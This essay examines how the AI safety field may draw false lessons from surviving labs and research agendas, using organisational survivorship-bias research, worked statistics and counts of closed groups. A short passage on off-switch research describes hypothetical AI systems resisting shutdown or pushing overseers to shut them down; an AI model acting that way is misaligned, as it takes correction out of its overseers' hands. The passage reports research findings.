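# What the AI safety field wrongly learns from surviving labs and research agendas

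## What does it mean for a field to learn from its survivors?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence, including the risk that very capable systems escape human control. The field is about twenty-five years old and was tiny for most of that time. People in it have to decide which organisations to join and which lines of research to fund. They have little to go on except earlier attempts, and they mostly see the ones that lasted. Scholars of organisations have known for more than twenty years that looking mostly at survivors can teach false lessons, and they have worked out in some detail which ones to expect.

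It is an open question whether AI safety has learned false lessons this way. A biased sample can still lead to correct conclusions, and some of the programmes that disappeared may have deserved to.

### How organisations learn from each other

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) gave the definition that much of the later work builds on: an organisation learns when its members turn inferences from history into routines that guide what they do. These routines include rules, procedures, technologies, strategies and shared beliefs about how the world works. A hospital's checklist is a routine, and so is a research institute's belief that only a certain kind of project is worth starting.

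Routines outlast the people who drew the inferences behind them. Newcomers learn these routines through training, imitation and professional contact, and so receive what Levitt and March call "the lessons, but not the history." Someone who enters AI safety through a fellowship may hear in the first week that experiments are productive and theory isn't, without knowing how many cases the advice is based on or which ones they were.

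An organisation usually has too little experience of its own to learn much from. Levitt and March think the shortage is worst where the environment changes rapidly, or where it holds many dangers that are each very unlikely, and both conditions fit AI safety rather well. The obvious remedy is vicarious learning, which means drawing lessons from what other organisations did and what became of them. This adds evidence, but when the cases depend on one another, organisations overestimate how much experience a lesson rests on, and some of what each one learns from the others repeats what it already believed.

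Borrowed experience also comes from a skewed sample. Jerker Denrell, who studies organisational behaviour, examined this problem in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). The organisations that people can observe at any moment have survived a selection process that eliminated a large fraction of the original population, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful survivors. Failure is therefore undersampled, meaning that failed organisations are underrepresented in the evidence. Survivorship bias is the error that can follow, when people treat the surviving cases as if they were all the cases. An observer who knows that failures are missing can try to avoid this error by allowing for them.

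Krakovsky (2004) reports Denrell's example that all successful executives brush their teeth. Nobody concludes that this made them successful, because everybody knows that unsuccessful executives brush their teeth too. But if the shared trait were a more plausible cause of success, such as concentrating on a single product, and nobody had looked at the companies that did this and did badly, the same inference would seem sound. When Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures, they told him "we haven't looked at failures, but that's because we're interested in success".

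A company with an unsuccessful strategy may go out of business, or it may change its approach and carry on. Either way, information about the strategy becomes scarce. Even complete records wouldn't settle everything, because people describe much the same decision as visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly, as Denrell told Krakovsky. Denrell also showed formally that a risky practice with no relation to performance in the whole population can look beneficial among the survivors.

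### A short history of AI safety

The field's first organisations were small institutes. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a safe advanced AI. It later turned to the dangers of advanced AI and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Most of the work was theoretical. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), researchers pictured a future AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value and asked what could go wrong. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of these idealised agents.

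Funding grew from 2015, when the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) entered the field. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events up to June 2026, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015 and $43.2 million in 2017. Most of the 2017 money was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, a laboratory started two years earlier with the support of Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

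Around 2020, large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, changed what researchers could study, and much of the field moved from hypothetical agents to experiments on existing systems. In the genealogy, foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. These shares partly reflect which events the compiler collected, but Burden and colleagues describe the same shift and say it began in the years after 2014.

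The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led governments to get involved in AI safety. Britain and the United States each launched an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. Meanwhile, the field had come to focus on the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) notes that concern about safety played at least some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

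These organisations are hardly independent cases. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, people who had just left OpenAI started both Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave grants to OpenAI, MIRI and many others. Two successes that share people or funding provide somewhat less evidence than two independent successes.

### Five kinds of ending

A research agenda is a sustained programme of work on one approach to making AI safe, and usually a few people or one organisation carry it. Agendas and organisations can end in at least five ways:

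- closure, as when the Future of Humanity Institute shut in April 2024;
- change of mission, or pivot, as when MIRI moved in 2024 from technical research to communications and policy;
- absorption into ordinary practice, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and is now a standard technique;
- fading, as with value learning, the attempt to have machines infer what people want, which produced few notable events after 2021 although papers still appear;
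- refutation, as when Soares and colleagues showed that simple ways of making an AI accept its own off switch do not work.

Only refutation counts directly against an idea. A closure may have resulted from a quarrel or a lack of money. Absorption is closer to success, though an odd kind, because the agenda stops looking like safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and treats the rise as a sign that the method had left the field for mainstream machine learning. People in AI safety still argue over whether RLHF "really" was safety research.

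Clean refutations seem scarce, and even the off-switch result is limited. The proposal was to give shutdown the right value among the system's goals. According to Burden and colleagues, if the value is too low, the system resists shutdown, and if it is too high, the system has a reason to make its overseers press the button. A system that is exactly indifferent has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome is less than excellent. This rules out a family of simple fixes but leaves open the larger problem of how to build an AI that people can correct.

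### Four lessons and who holds them

People rarely write down both a lesson and the cases they drew it from. But four beliefs about what works in AI safety can be traced to particular people or documents, some much more firmly than others.

The best-documented lesson is that safety-minded people should build frontier labs. Anthropic explains in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it exists largely because its founders thought safety research had to be done on frontier systems, which requires an institution that can work with large models and also put safety first. It argues that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how a method behaves as models grow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) presents the same position as a "calculated bet": if powerful AI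 is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

This argument is about how research works and doesn't depend on observing surviving labs. Survivorship bias could enter later, if people take the labs' growth as proof that the bet was right. The field is also divided. Five of the 17 experts McLean interviewed thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing.

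In the same interviews, which ran from March 2023 to February 2024, Adrià Garriga-Alonso gave the plainest statement of another lesson, that experiments on real models succeed where abstract theory failed. "I think the theory-only projects of the past did not work that well," he told McLean, and on that basis he expected the current ones to go the same way. Evan Hubinger also thought that the best work was now all empirical, but he put this down to changed circumstances. When MIRI did its theoretical work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so he thought theory was the best anyone could do. McLean approached some of MIRI's staff, but none were available, so they did not get to answer the criticism. Anthropic takes a milder view, expecting empirically grounded research to matter most while keeping a place for theory.

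Another belief is that money is better spent on research than on advocacy. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed grants on AI governance, explained the reasoning behind a similar view in 2020, in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He could not tell whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", and it matters to funders because a chance of harm lowers a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value drops to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, at $50,000 each.

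So Open Philanthropy favoured training people and research that might show which policies would help. It also paid for advocacy where it had come to trust the goal, and Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, describe a later programme that includes a good deal of policy work. The blunter version of the belief comes from critics who think funders hold it. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* blames the American advocacy group's closure partly on its own hiring mistakes and partly on funders' bias towards research. Muehlhauser's argument rests on uncertainty about consequences, not on any record of which advocacy groups had done well or badly.

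The last lesson is that people can write off an agenda once its founders have dropped it, though it is hard to find anyone who says so outright. *A genealogy of AI safety* comes closest with its remark that agent foundations "leaves the research stage" with MIRI's change of mission. But the next remark is that nobody had solved the problem, and the paper elsewhere includes the point that work on the subject is still being published. Garriga-Alonso expresses a related pessimism about current theoretical programmes, but he was judging a style of work, not reacting to its founders' departure. If the belief does influence the field, it is probably through habit, as funders and students drift away from an agenda after its best-known advocates leave, without anyone having to argue that the idea was wrong.

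## How do missing failures produce a false lesson?

Denrell's 2003 paper describes a population of organisations, some of which follow a practice that makes both very good and very bad results more common but leaves average performance unchanged. The worst performers then close. An observer who later compares the remaining organisations will find that those with the practice are doing better, and will probably recommend it.

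The observer can draw a false lesson from accurate data. The practice produced as many extra failures as extra successes, but the failures are gone, so the observer sees only the successes. Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015) state the general result in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*. If performance follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and only organisations above some threshold survive, the survivors' expected performance rises with the variance, a measure of how widely results spread.

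### Two practices with the same average

Suppose 100 cautious and 100 risky organisations start out, and each ends up with a performance score. Both groups average 0. The standard deviation, written σ, measures how far scores typically fall from the average, and it is 1 for the cautious group and 3 for the risky one. Any organisation that scores below −1 disappears. The average score of the survivors is then

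σ × φ(c/σ) / Φ(c/σ)

Here c is the distance from the average down to the cut-off, so c = 1, and c/σ is that distance in standard deviations. Φ and φ describe the standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Φ(c/σ) is the share of that distribution below c/σ. Because the distribution is symmetrical, this is also the share of organisations that score above the cut-off and survive. φ(c/σ) is the height of the distribution's curve at c/σ.

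For the cautious group c/σ is 1, and the survivors' average is 1 × 0.2420 / 0.8413 = 0.29. For the risky group c/σ is 1/3, and the survivors' average is 3 × 0.3774 / 0.6306 = 1.80.

| | Cautious | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Number at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Average of all 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Number that disappeared | 16 | 37 |
| Average of those that disappeared | −1.53 | −3.06 |
| Number that survived | 84 | 63 |
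| Average of the survivors | 0.29 | 1.80 |
| Number scoring above 2 | 2 | 25 |

Someone who sees only the survivors would conclude that taking risks adds about 1.5 points, when it adds nothing. The 37 risky organisations that closed did badly enough to cancel out the gains of the 63 that survived.

The distortion gets worse if people look mainly at the most successful cases. About 92% of the organisations scoring above 2 are risky, as are 99% of those scoring above 3. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a related model, published by the organisation theorist James March in 1991, in which many firms compete to come first. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is more and more likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its average. This distortion can arise even if every firm survives, as long as people pay attention only to the winner.

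Later results sometimes show that the lesson is false. If organisations get a fresh score every year, the risky survivors' average will drop from 1.80 to about 0 the next year, because the luck that saved them doesn't repeat. But if early luck has lasting effects, the survivors stay ahead, so their later results won't expose the false lesson.

### Unreliable and concentrated practices

Ordinary risk-taking is only one way to widen the spread of results. Denrell's 2003 paper predicts that unreliable practices, uninformed practices and practices that concentrate resources will look better among survivors than they are.

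The example also applies to concentration. Suppose the result of any single project has a standard deviation of 3. An organisation that puts its whole budget into one project then has a standard deviation of 3. Another organisation divides its budget evenly among nine unrelated projects, so its result is their average. The standard deviation of that average shrinks with the square root of the number of projects, which gives 3/√9 = 1. These are the risky and the cautious organisation from the table, so among survivors, concentrating on one project will seem to add 1.5 points.

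For this reason, Denrell (2005) warned *Harvard Business Review* readers in *Selection bias and the perils of benchmarking* that "focusing on the core" may also lead to failure. He gave Krakovsky the examples of Kodak and Xerox.

Unreliability has much the same effect. If an organisation carries out its plans erratically, and the errors help about as often as they hurt, its results vary more but are no better or worse on average. Guessing also usually makes results vary more than finding out first. In practice, reliability and good information probably raise the average too, in which case the bias makes a real benefit look smaller than it is.

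Denrell told Krakovsky that the idea came to him at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said these entrepreneurs were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought the same traits were "necessary in order to fail spectacularly", because a bad idea costs far more when its champion is persuasive and won't give up. AI safety has had founders who kept going for years while most of their colleagues in computer science thought the subject was absurd. Some turned out to be right early, but the ones who were mistaken would be harder to find now.

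The mechanism may also explain some accepted findings about real companies. Studies have found that organisations exposed to more competition later become more viable. The organisation theorist William Barnett argued that this was partly because competition makes them learn, but he also suggested an alternative, which Denrell, Fang and Liu set out. Suppose competition pushes each organisation into some action that is as likely to hurt as to help. Viability then varies more but doesn't improve on average, and because the least viable organisations fail, the survivors look stronger. This could happen without any learning, though it doesn't rule learning out.

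### When the bias shrinks, vanishes or reverses

The size of the error depends on who disappears and what effect the practice really has. The next table shows the example with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change to the example | Cautious survivors' average | Risky survivors' average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 1.80 |
| Only scores below −6 lead to closure | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Half of those below −1 survive anyway | 0.13 | 0.69 |
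| Closures are unrelated to performance | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The risky practice lowers the true average by 1 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Scores above 1 disappear instead of scores below −1 | −0.29 | −1.80 |

Survivorship bias arises only when performance affects which organisations close. If they close for unrelated reasons, such as a founder falling ill or a landlord selling the building, the survivors are a fair sample of everyone who started. A loyal donor who keeps a poor performer going also makes the sample fairer, even if the money does little other good.

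Comparing survivors can still mislead when the risky practice does change the average. If the practice lowers organisations' true average by one point, its survivors still look more than a point better than the cautious ones. It would have to lower the true average by about 5.7 points before the two groups of survivors looked the same, and by then only about 6 in 100 of the organisations using it would be left. If the practice instead raises the true average by one point, its survivors will look about two points better, so observers would be right that it helps but would overestimate how much.

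The bias can also make a real benefit look smaller. Suppose results under two practices have the same standard deviation of 1, but one practice raises the average by a point. More of the weak performers using the worse practice close, which raises the average among its survivors, so the difference between the two groups of survivors is only 0.77. Kalnins (2007), in *Sample selection and theory development*, makes the general point that selection can create a relationship with no cause behind it or cancel one that a real cause produced. An observer who learns that a sample consists of survivors therefore can't assume that every apparent advantage is overstated.

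The last row of the table describes a field that successful agendas leave, roughly as RLHF did. If many good agendas leave this way, those still counted as AI safety will make ambitious work look worse than it was. An unbiased sample would need to include the agendas that were absorbed elsewhere as well as those that were abandoned.

An observer who knows how many organisations started can judge the typical result much better, even without scores for the ones that closed. Suppose 63 of 100 risky organisations remain and the other 37 closed because they did worse. The observer can rank all 100 with those 37 at the bottom, and the organisation in the middle scores about 0. The middle of the cautious group also scores about 0, so the apparent advantage of risk disappears. This method depends on knowing why the 37 closed.

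People may fail to make the adjustment even when they could. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong evidence that players neglected selection in an investment game where they could learn from other people's outcomes. According to an earlier version, they did so despite having full information about how the data arose. The error was worse when the other players were more sophisticated, presumably because such players take on only the more promising projects, so the outcomes others see look better.

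Giving people actual numbers may work better than explaining the process. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler, 2026) found that people underestimate failures in more than 30 areas of life, and attributed this to underreporting. For example, the public knows of about one species extinction in three. Correcting the figures made educators less keen on harsh punishments such as school suspensions. These tasks differed from the investment game, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a count of closed organisations would help more than a reminder that some have closed.

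### Studying only the ideas that caught on

Selection can also happen earlier, when people decide which ideas to examine. Denrell and Balázs Kovács used simulations to study this in *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies* (2008). Scholars of how practices spread mostly choose practices that spread widely, since these leave more data. They therefore underestimate contagion, the tendency of each adoption to make further adoptions more likely.

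A sample of eventual successes understates contagion, though one might expect it to do the opposite. Contagion means that practices with many adopters gain more, while practices with few adopters stall. The sample leaves out the practices that stalled. Every practice in it grew, even when it had hardly any adopters, so the number of adopters seems to matter less than it does.

The same paper examined a well-known pattern in the growth of industries. As the number of firms rises, the rate at which new firms enter first increases and then falls. Sociologists had explained this by saying that a growing industry first gains legitimacy and later suffers from competition. Denrell and Kovács simulated industries in which the number of firms went up or down by one at random, and kept only the industries that became large. The pattern still appeared, although the simulation included neither legitimacy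 nor competition.

In a follow-up with real data, *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, Denrell and Kovács (2015) tracked 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* between 1990 and 2006 to test whether a word that had just become more popular would gain further. Most of the words never caught on. Across the full set, words that had just risen in popularity got about 21% fewer mentions the next year than otherwise similar words with no change. But among the 977 words that had once been popular and later faded, the kind that researchers who study fashions usually choose, those that had just risen got about 12% more mentions, which made it seem that a rise in popularity led to further gains.

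The second result is statistically weak. Denrell and Kovács also note that the gap between the two samples is larger than their simulations predict, so momentum may be real for very popular words but not for others. The full sample also includes misspellings, which some people would say never had a chance of catching on. Still, someone who studied only the 977 words would have no reason to suspect any of this.

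Value learning may count as a failed research agenda, but people remember it because it once had a following. An idea that one researcher pursued for a year and nobody took up isn't in the histories. A historian could collect every famous failure in AI safety and still have a selected sample, much like the 977 words.

### Different words for the same conduct

An observer may also misjudge which organisations followed which practice, because people may label a decision only after they know its result. In Denrell's example, they call it "visionary" if it succeeded and "reckless" if it failed. He considers this problem more insidious than the shortage of data, and told Krakovsky that statistical techniques could compensate for the shortage.

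*Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) gives the example of Dell. In February 2005 the computer maker was first in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of the world's most admired companies. Two years later its results had slumped, Michael Dell had removed the chief executive, and commentators were writing about complacency and hubris. *Business Week* blamed the company's belief that its business model would always keep it ahead. Dell may have changed in those two years, but it is also easy to admire a company's confidence in its business model while the model is working. In research reviewed in *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Liu and De Rond, 2016), people treated executives as heroes or villains according to how things turned out, even when their decisions were identical.

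Suppose the example includes all 100 risky organisations, with no failures missing, and each of them concentrated on a single idea. Commentators call the 50 that scored above 0 "focused" and the 50 that scored below it "stubborn". The focused organisations average 2.39 and the stubborn ones −2.39, so focus seems to add nearly five points, three times the original error, although all 100 did the same thing.

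To avoid this, someone would have to record what each organisation did in terms that don't depend on the result, such as the number of projects it ran or the share of its budget that went to the largest one. For safety organisations, the best evidence would be plans and grant applications written before anyone knew the outcome.

### How well does this fit AI safety?

AI safety has perhaps two hundred organisations, most of them small and many dependent on grants. A company with poor results eventually runs out of money, but a grant-funded institute closes when its funders lose interest, which may have little to do with the quality of its work. Even among ordinary companies, survival depends less on performance than it does in the model. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) cites research showing that when entrepreneurs give up depends partly on what other jobs they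 could get, and that well-connected firms can survive for a long time despite being inefficient. Both probably happen in AI safety, where frontier labs hire from the same pool of people and a few funders know many of the applicants.

Funders also can't observe how much an institute has reduced the risk from AI, only its papers, staff and reputation. Suppose closures depend on these visible signs, which have a correlation of 0.3 with the institute's real contribution. If real contributions are spread as widely as the signs, the survivors' average real contribution is 0.3 times the figure in the first table: 0.09 for cautious institutes and 0.54 for risky ones. The bias about what makes an institute useful is then much smaller, while the bias about what makes one look impressive is unchanged.

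The model applies one cut-off to everyone, but funders may not. Some grantmakers accept a high rate of failure from ambitious projects while expecting steady output from conventional ones. If they stop funding cautious institutes that score below 0 but keep funding risky ones unless they score below −3, the surviving cautious institutes average 0.80 and the surviving risky ones 0.86, so risk hardly looks better.

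The bell curve is also a doubtful assumption, and correcting it has the opposite effect. Much research leads nowhere, and a few projects matter enormously. A safe agenda might always produce 1 unit of value, while an ambitious one produces 10 units one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Both are worth 1 unit on average. But if the ambitious agendas that produced nothing disappear, the remaining ones each produced 10 units, and the safe agenda looks like a waste of talent.

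The 92% figure assumes that equal numbers of cautious and risky organisations started. If only 20 out of 200 were risky, about five risky and four cautious ones would score above 2. With so few, one lucky grant could change which group seemed to dominate. The model also treats each organisation's result as independent, but several can close at once when a large funder changes its mind.

Age isn't a reliable sign of quality either. Denrell and colleagues simulated 50 firms, each with either high or low skill, whose performance was skill plus luck. Each firm drew its luck once and kept it. In each round, new firms replaced the worst 10%. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When extreme luck was much more common than under a bell curve, the share rose at first, then fell back close to its starting level of 50%. To last a hundred rounds, a firm needed extremely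 high performance, which came mostly from luck. The share didn't fall back when firms drew new luck every round, because each round was then a separate test of skill. An institute that received a very large grant in its first year would have had the kind of luck that lasts.

Liu and Tsay note that copying the successful can still be sensible, since the most successful may be better as well as luckier. The filter may also be weaker in AI safety than in an old industry, because organisations only a few years old have had little time to fail. The field is small enough that people who have worked in it for a decade may remember many of the organisations that closed, but it is growing fast, and its many newcomers don't have those memories.

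## How many safety organisations and agendas have ended, and who kept count?

Newcomers to AI safety have to rely on written records to learn which organisations closed before they arrived. Since 2023 several people have published lists of the field's organisations and agendas, mainly to show newcomers and funders what is going on now. Most of these lists also include some endings. Their counts differ, partly because the compilers looked in different places and partly because they had different ideas of what counts as an ending.

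### Three closures in 21 years

*A genealogy of AI safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, covers the longest period, from 2005 to mid-2026. It includes 129 actors and 18 research directions, and lists 24 foundings in 2024 alone but only 3 closures and 11 changes of mission in the whole period.

Those 14 endings belong to ten organisations, because some appear more than once. MIRI, for example, changed its mission in 2013, 2018 and 2024. The three closures are the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that collapsed in 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it; the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in May 2024; and the Future of Humanity Institute. Only the last was a research institute. Taken literally, the data would mean that one safety institute closed in 21 years.

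The compiler warns against taking the event counts literally, because they reflect how much the compiler collected rather than how much happened. Recent years have more entries because their sources are still online. Many of the foundings came from an analysis of the field's growth posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. New organisations are also easier to find than closed ones, since they announce themselves, put up websites and advertise jobs.

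The count of three closures is too low because it omits two endings known from other sources. AI Safety Support, which helped people start working in the field, announced an indefinite pause in 2023, and the Center for AI Policy closed in 2025.

The growth analysis the compiler used was probably *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), since many of the same young organisations appear in both. Its table of 70 technical research groups has a column for the year of closure, which is filled in for three groups: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the NYU Alignment Research Group, all with 2024.

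The dates in the table allow a rough check. By 2025 the groups had existed for a combined total of about 280 years, and three had closed. At that rate, a new group could expect to last about 90 years, which is hard to believe of small teams that depend on grants. If one group in twenty closed each year, there would have been about 14 closures over the same 280 years.

The method probably explains this. The analysis's author searched for organisations in 2025 with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. A group that opened in 2012 and closed in 2015 would be hard to find that way. Only five groups in the table were founded before 2015, and three of them are still operating.

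Forgotten failures also affect the estimate of the field's growth, which the author puts at 24% a year for technical organisations. All five of those early groups were active in 2015, and the author counts 68 active organisations in 2025, which is growth of about 30% a year. If another five groups were active in 2015 but have since disappeared without a record, the true figure is 21%.

### Do research directions die?

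The genealogy's compiler is more confident about ideas than about organisations, and concludes that a research direction "rarely just dies". Some directions are rising, such as interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Others have merged into ordinary AI research, as reward modelling did when it became RLHF. The rest have faded, such as agent foundations and early macrostrategy, the broad study of risks to humanity's future.

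It can be hard to tell whether a research direction merged or faded. The compiler lists value learning as merged, but could just as well have listed it as faded.

The main evidence that research directions survive is that papers on them still appear. This is weak evidence because the number of AI safety papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, so a direction can lose most of its share of the field and still have more papers than before. The compiler also cautions that searches for broad phrases such as "value learning" pick up unrelated work.

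All 18 directions were once popular enough to get a name, like the faded words in Denrell and Kovács's study. The data therefore support only the narrower claim that researchers seldom stop using the name of a well-known direction altogether, though they may have abandoned the original plan.

### Following 22 agendas from 2023 to 2025

A better test would start with a list of agendas from some past date and check what became of each one. The yearly Shallow reviews make this possible. The first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), was partly a response to the field having, in its words, almost no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed". But it set out to list agendas that were still live. According to the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, it included an agenda if the lead author had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked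 on it.

The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), began from the previous year's list. The editors moved agendas with no public output that year to a separate section and put those they knew to be inactive in a "Graveyard". They did the same in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

The 2023 survey opens with agendas for understanding existing models and for controlling them. The table tracks the first 22 that have a summary, from capability evaluations to reward learning. They are matched to later entries by content because many titles changed.

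| What had happened by the 2025 edition | Number | Agendas, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Much the same heading | 9 | tests of dangerous capabilities; red-teaming (attacking models to find flaws); concept-based interpretability; causal abstraction; developmental interpretability; activation engineering (two entries, later merged); AI control; reward learning |
| A new heading | 7 | model anomalies; full reverse-engineering of models; prosaic alignment; safety scaffolds; indirect deception monitoring; externalised reasoning oversight; the brain's social instincts |
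| No entry of its own | 5 | EleutherAI's interpretability work; the start-up Leap; mechanistic anomaly detection; editing single facts in a model; imitation learning |
| In a Graveyard | 1 | interactions between language models, studied by the Alignment of Complex Systems group |

So the editors recorded that one of 22 agendas had ended in two years. That agenda was a project whose group continued, since the Alignment of Complex Systems researchers appear in the 2025 edition under a different heading.

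Seven more agendas had been renamed, so anyone searching for their old titles would have wrongly counted them as ended. "Prosaic alignment", which means adjusting a model by training it on feedback about its output, became "iterative alignment", and work on strange quirks of language models became "model psychopathology". Some of the new titles may also reflect a change in the work. The 2023 entry on reverse-engineering describes a complete reconstruction of what a model computes, but by 2025 there was also an entry for "pragmatic interpretability", whose researchers work without such a reconstruction.

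Externalised reasoning oversight is the most instructive case. In 2023 this was a project at Anthropic to make models write out their actual reasoning so that people could check it. The 2024 editors found no public output and moved it to the silent list, and someone taking stock then would probably have called it a failed agenda. A year later, "chain of thought monitoring", based on much the same idea, had 17 outputs from researchers at several organisations. One part of the original plan had become doubtful by then. It included penalising a model for dangerous-seeming reasoning, but Arb Research, which produced the 2025 edition, notes that the method fails if training pressure makes the reasoning obscure.

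An agenda can also seem to have ended because a survey left it out by mistake. Steve Byrnes's neuroscience-inspired work was in the 2023 survey but missing from the first version of the next one. He commented that he was still working on it, and the editors put it back. If an agenda's only researcher had lost interest in the field, nobody would have written that comment.

That leaves the five agendas without an entry. EleutherAI and Leap probably lost theirs because the 2025 editors reorganised the list by type of solution, having previously given more space to particular people and groups. EleutherAI hadn't closed, since *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts it as active. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model produces a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason, is now part of another entry. The later editions don't explain why imitation learning and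 the editing of single facts have no entry. Researchers may have given up on them, or the editors may have stopped thinking of them as separate agendas.

Between one and six of the 22 therefore really ended. If 1 in 22 ends every two years, about 89% of agendas will remain after five years, and if 6 in 22 do, about 45% will. Neither figure fits the lead author's impression. He wrote in the first survey that the live agendas had "changed completely" since he entered the field five years earlier. He may have been exaggerating, or agendas may last longer now that there is more money. Many of the agendas he remembered may also have survived under new names.

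Yearly surveys also tend to miss short-lived agendas. An agenda that lasts six months has only an even chance of being active when a survey is taken, while one that lasts five years will be active for about five surveys. The 22 agendas are therefore more durable than the typical agenda that gets started, and the true rate of endings is probably higher.

### What counts as gone?

People who agree about the facts may still disagree about whether anything has ended. MIRI, which turned to policy in 2024, is the clearest example. The genealogy's compiler treats this as a change of mission. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists it as a closure in the table of technical groups and as a new organisation, founded in 2024, in the table of non-technical ones, so the same decision is counted as both a failure and a founding.

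OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level. The genealogy lists the team as closed, but the 2024 Shallow review puts only "the name" of the team in its Graveyard. A reader objected in the comments that OpenAI had dissolved the whole team and that its leaders had left. A contributor to the survey replied that related work continued in another OpenAI group and elsewhere in the field, and the reader accepted that the agenda was alive. By the end of 2025, Arb Research could find "no named successor" at OpenAI. The team closed but its agenda survived, so whether Superalignment belongs in a list of failures depends on whether the list counts teams or agendas.

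The same Graveyard lists David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, but the laboratory had moved to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and the survey lists it there as an active group. The Graveyard also lists MIRI's agent foundations programme, with a note that some of the researchers continue elsewhere. The survey's 2025 edition has an entry for agent foundations with ten outputs, all from people working outside that programme or after it ended.

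A lack of public output doesn't reliably show that an organisation has ended, either. The 2025 editors found no public technical safety output from the company Conjecture, but they believed it was still active.

The AISafety.com map, a directory of the field's organisations and resources, has the opposite problem, because dormant projects can stay on the live part of the map. *Map of AI Safety v2* explains that the map's makers added a "graveyard" because they saw value in being able to view discontinued projects. But in March 2026 the live part still included Ought, a research lab that the 2024 Shallow review discussed under the name of its main product, the research assistant Elicit. It also included the NYU Alignment Research Group, which closed in 2024 according to the growth analysis, and AI Safety Support, as the home of a list of links.

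Dormant entries are sometimes deliberately kept on the map. It describes the blog of Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, as no longer active but worth reading for its archive. That is sensible in a guide for newcomers, but it means the map's live entries can't serve as a count of what is still running.

### Estimating the closures that nobody listed

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. If a third of the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contained about a third of all the fish in the lake. The estimate of the total, N, is

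N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both. This is called capture-recapture, and it also works with two incomplete lists of the same thing.

The genealogy and the growth analysis each list three closures, and only the Future of Humanity Institute is on both lists. The estimate is therefore 3 × 3 / 1 = 9 closures. Together the lists name five, so about four would be missing from both.

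With such small numbers, almost any decision about what to count changes the answer.

| What counts as an ending | n₁ (genealogy) | n₂ (growth analysis) | m | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closures, as each list has them | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| The same, without MIRI, which still exists | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| The same as the first row, without the FTX fund and the OpenAI team | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Changes of mission as well as closures | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 |

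A standard correction for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, lowers the first estimate from 9 to 7. If the lists had shared two names instead of one, the uncorrected estimate would have been 4.5, and there would have been four different names across both lists.

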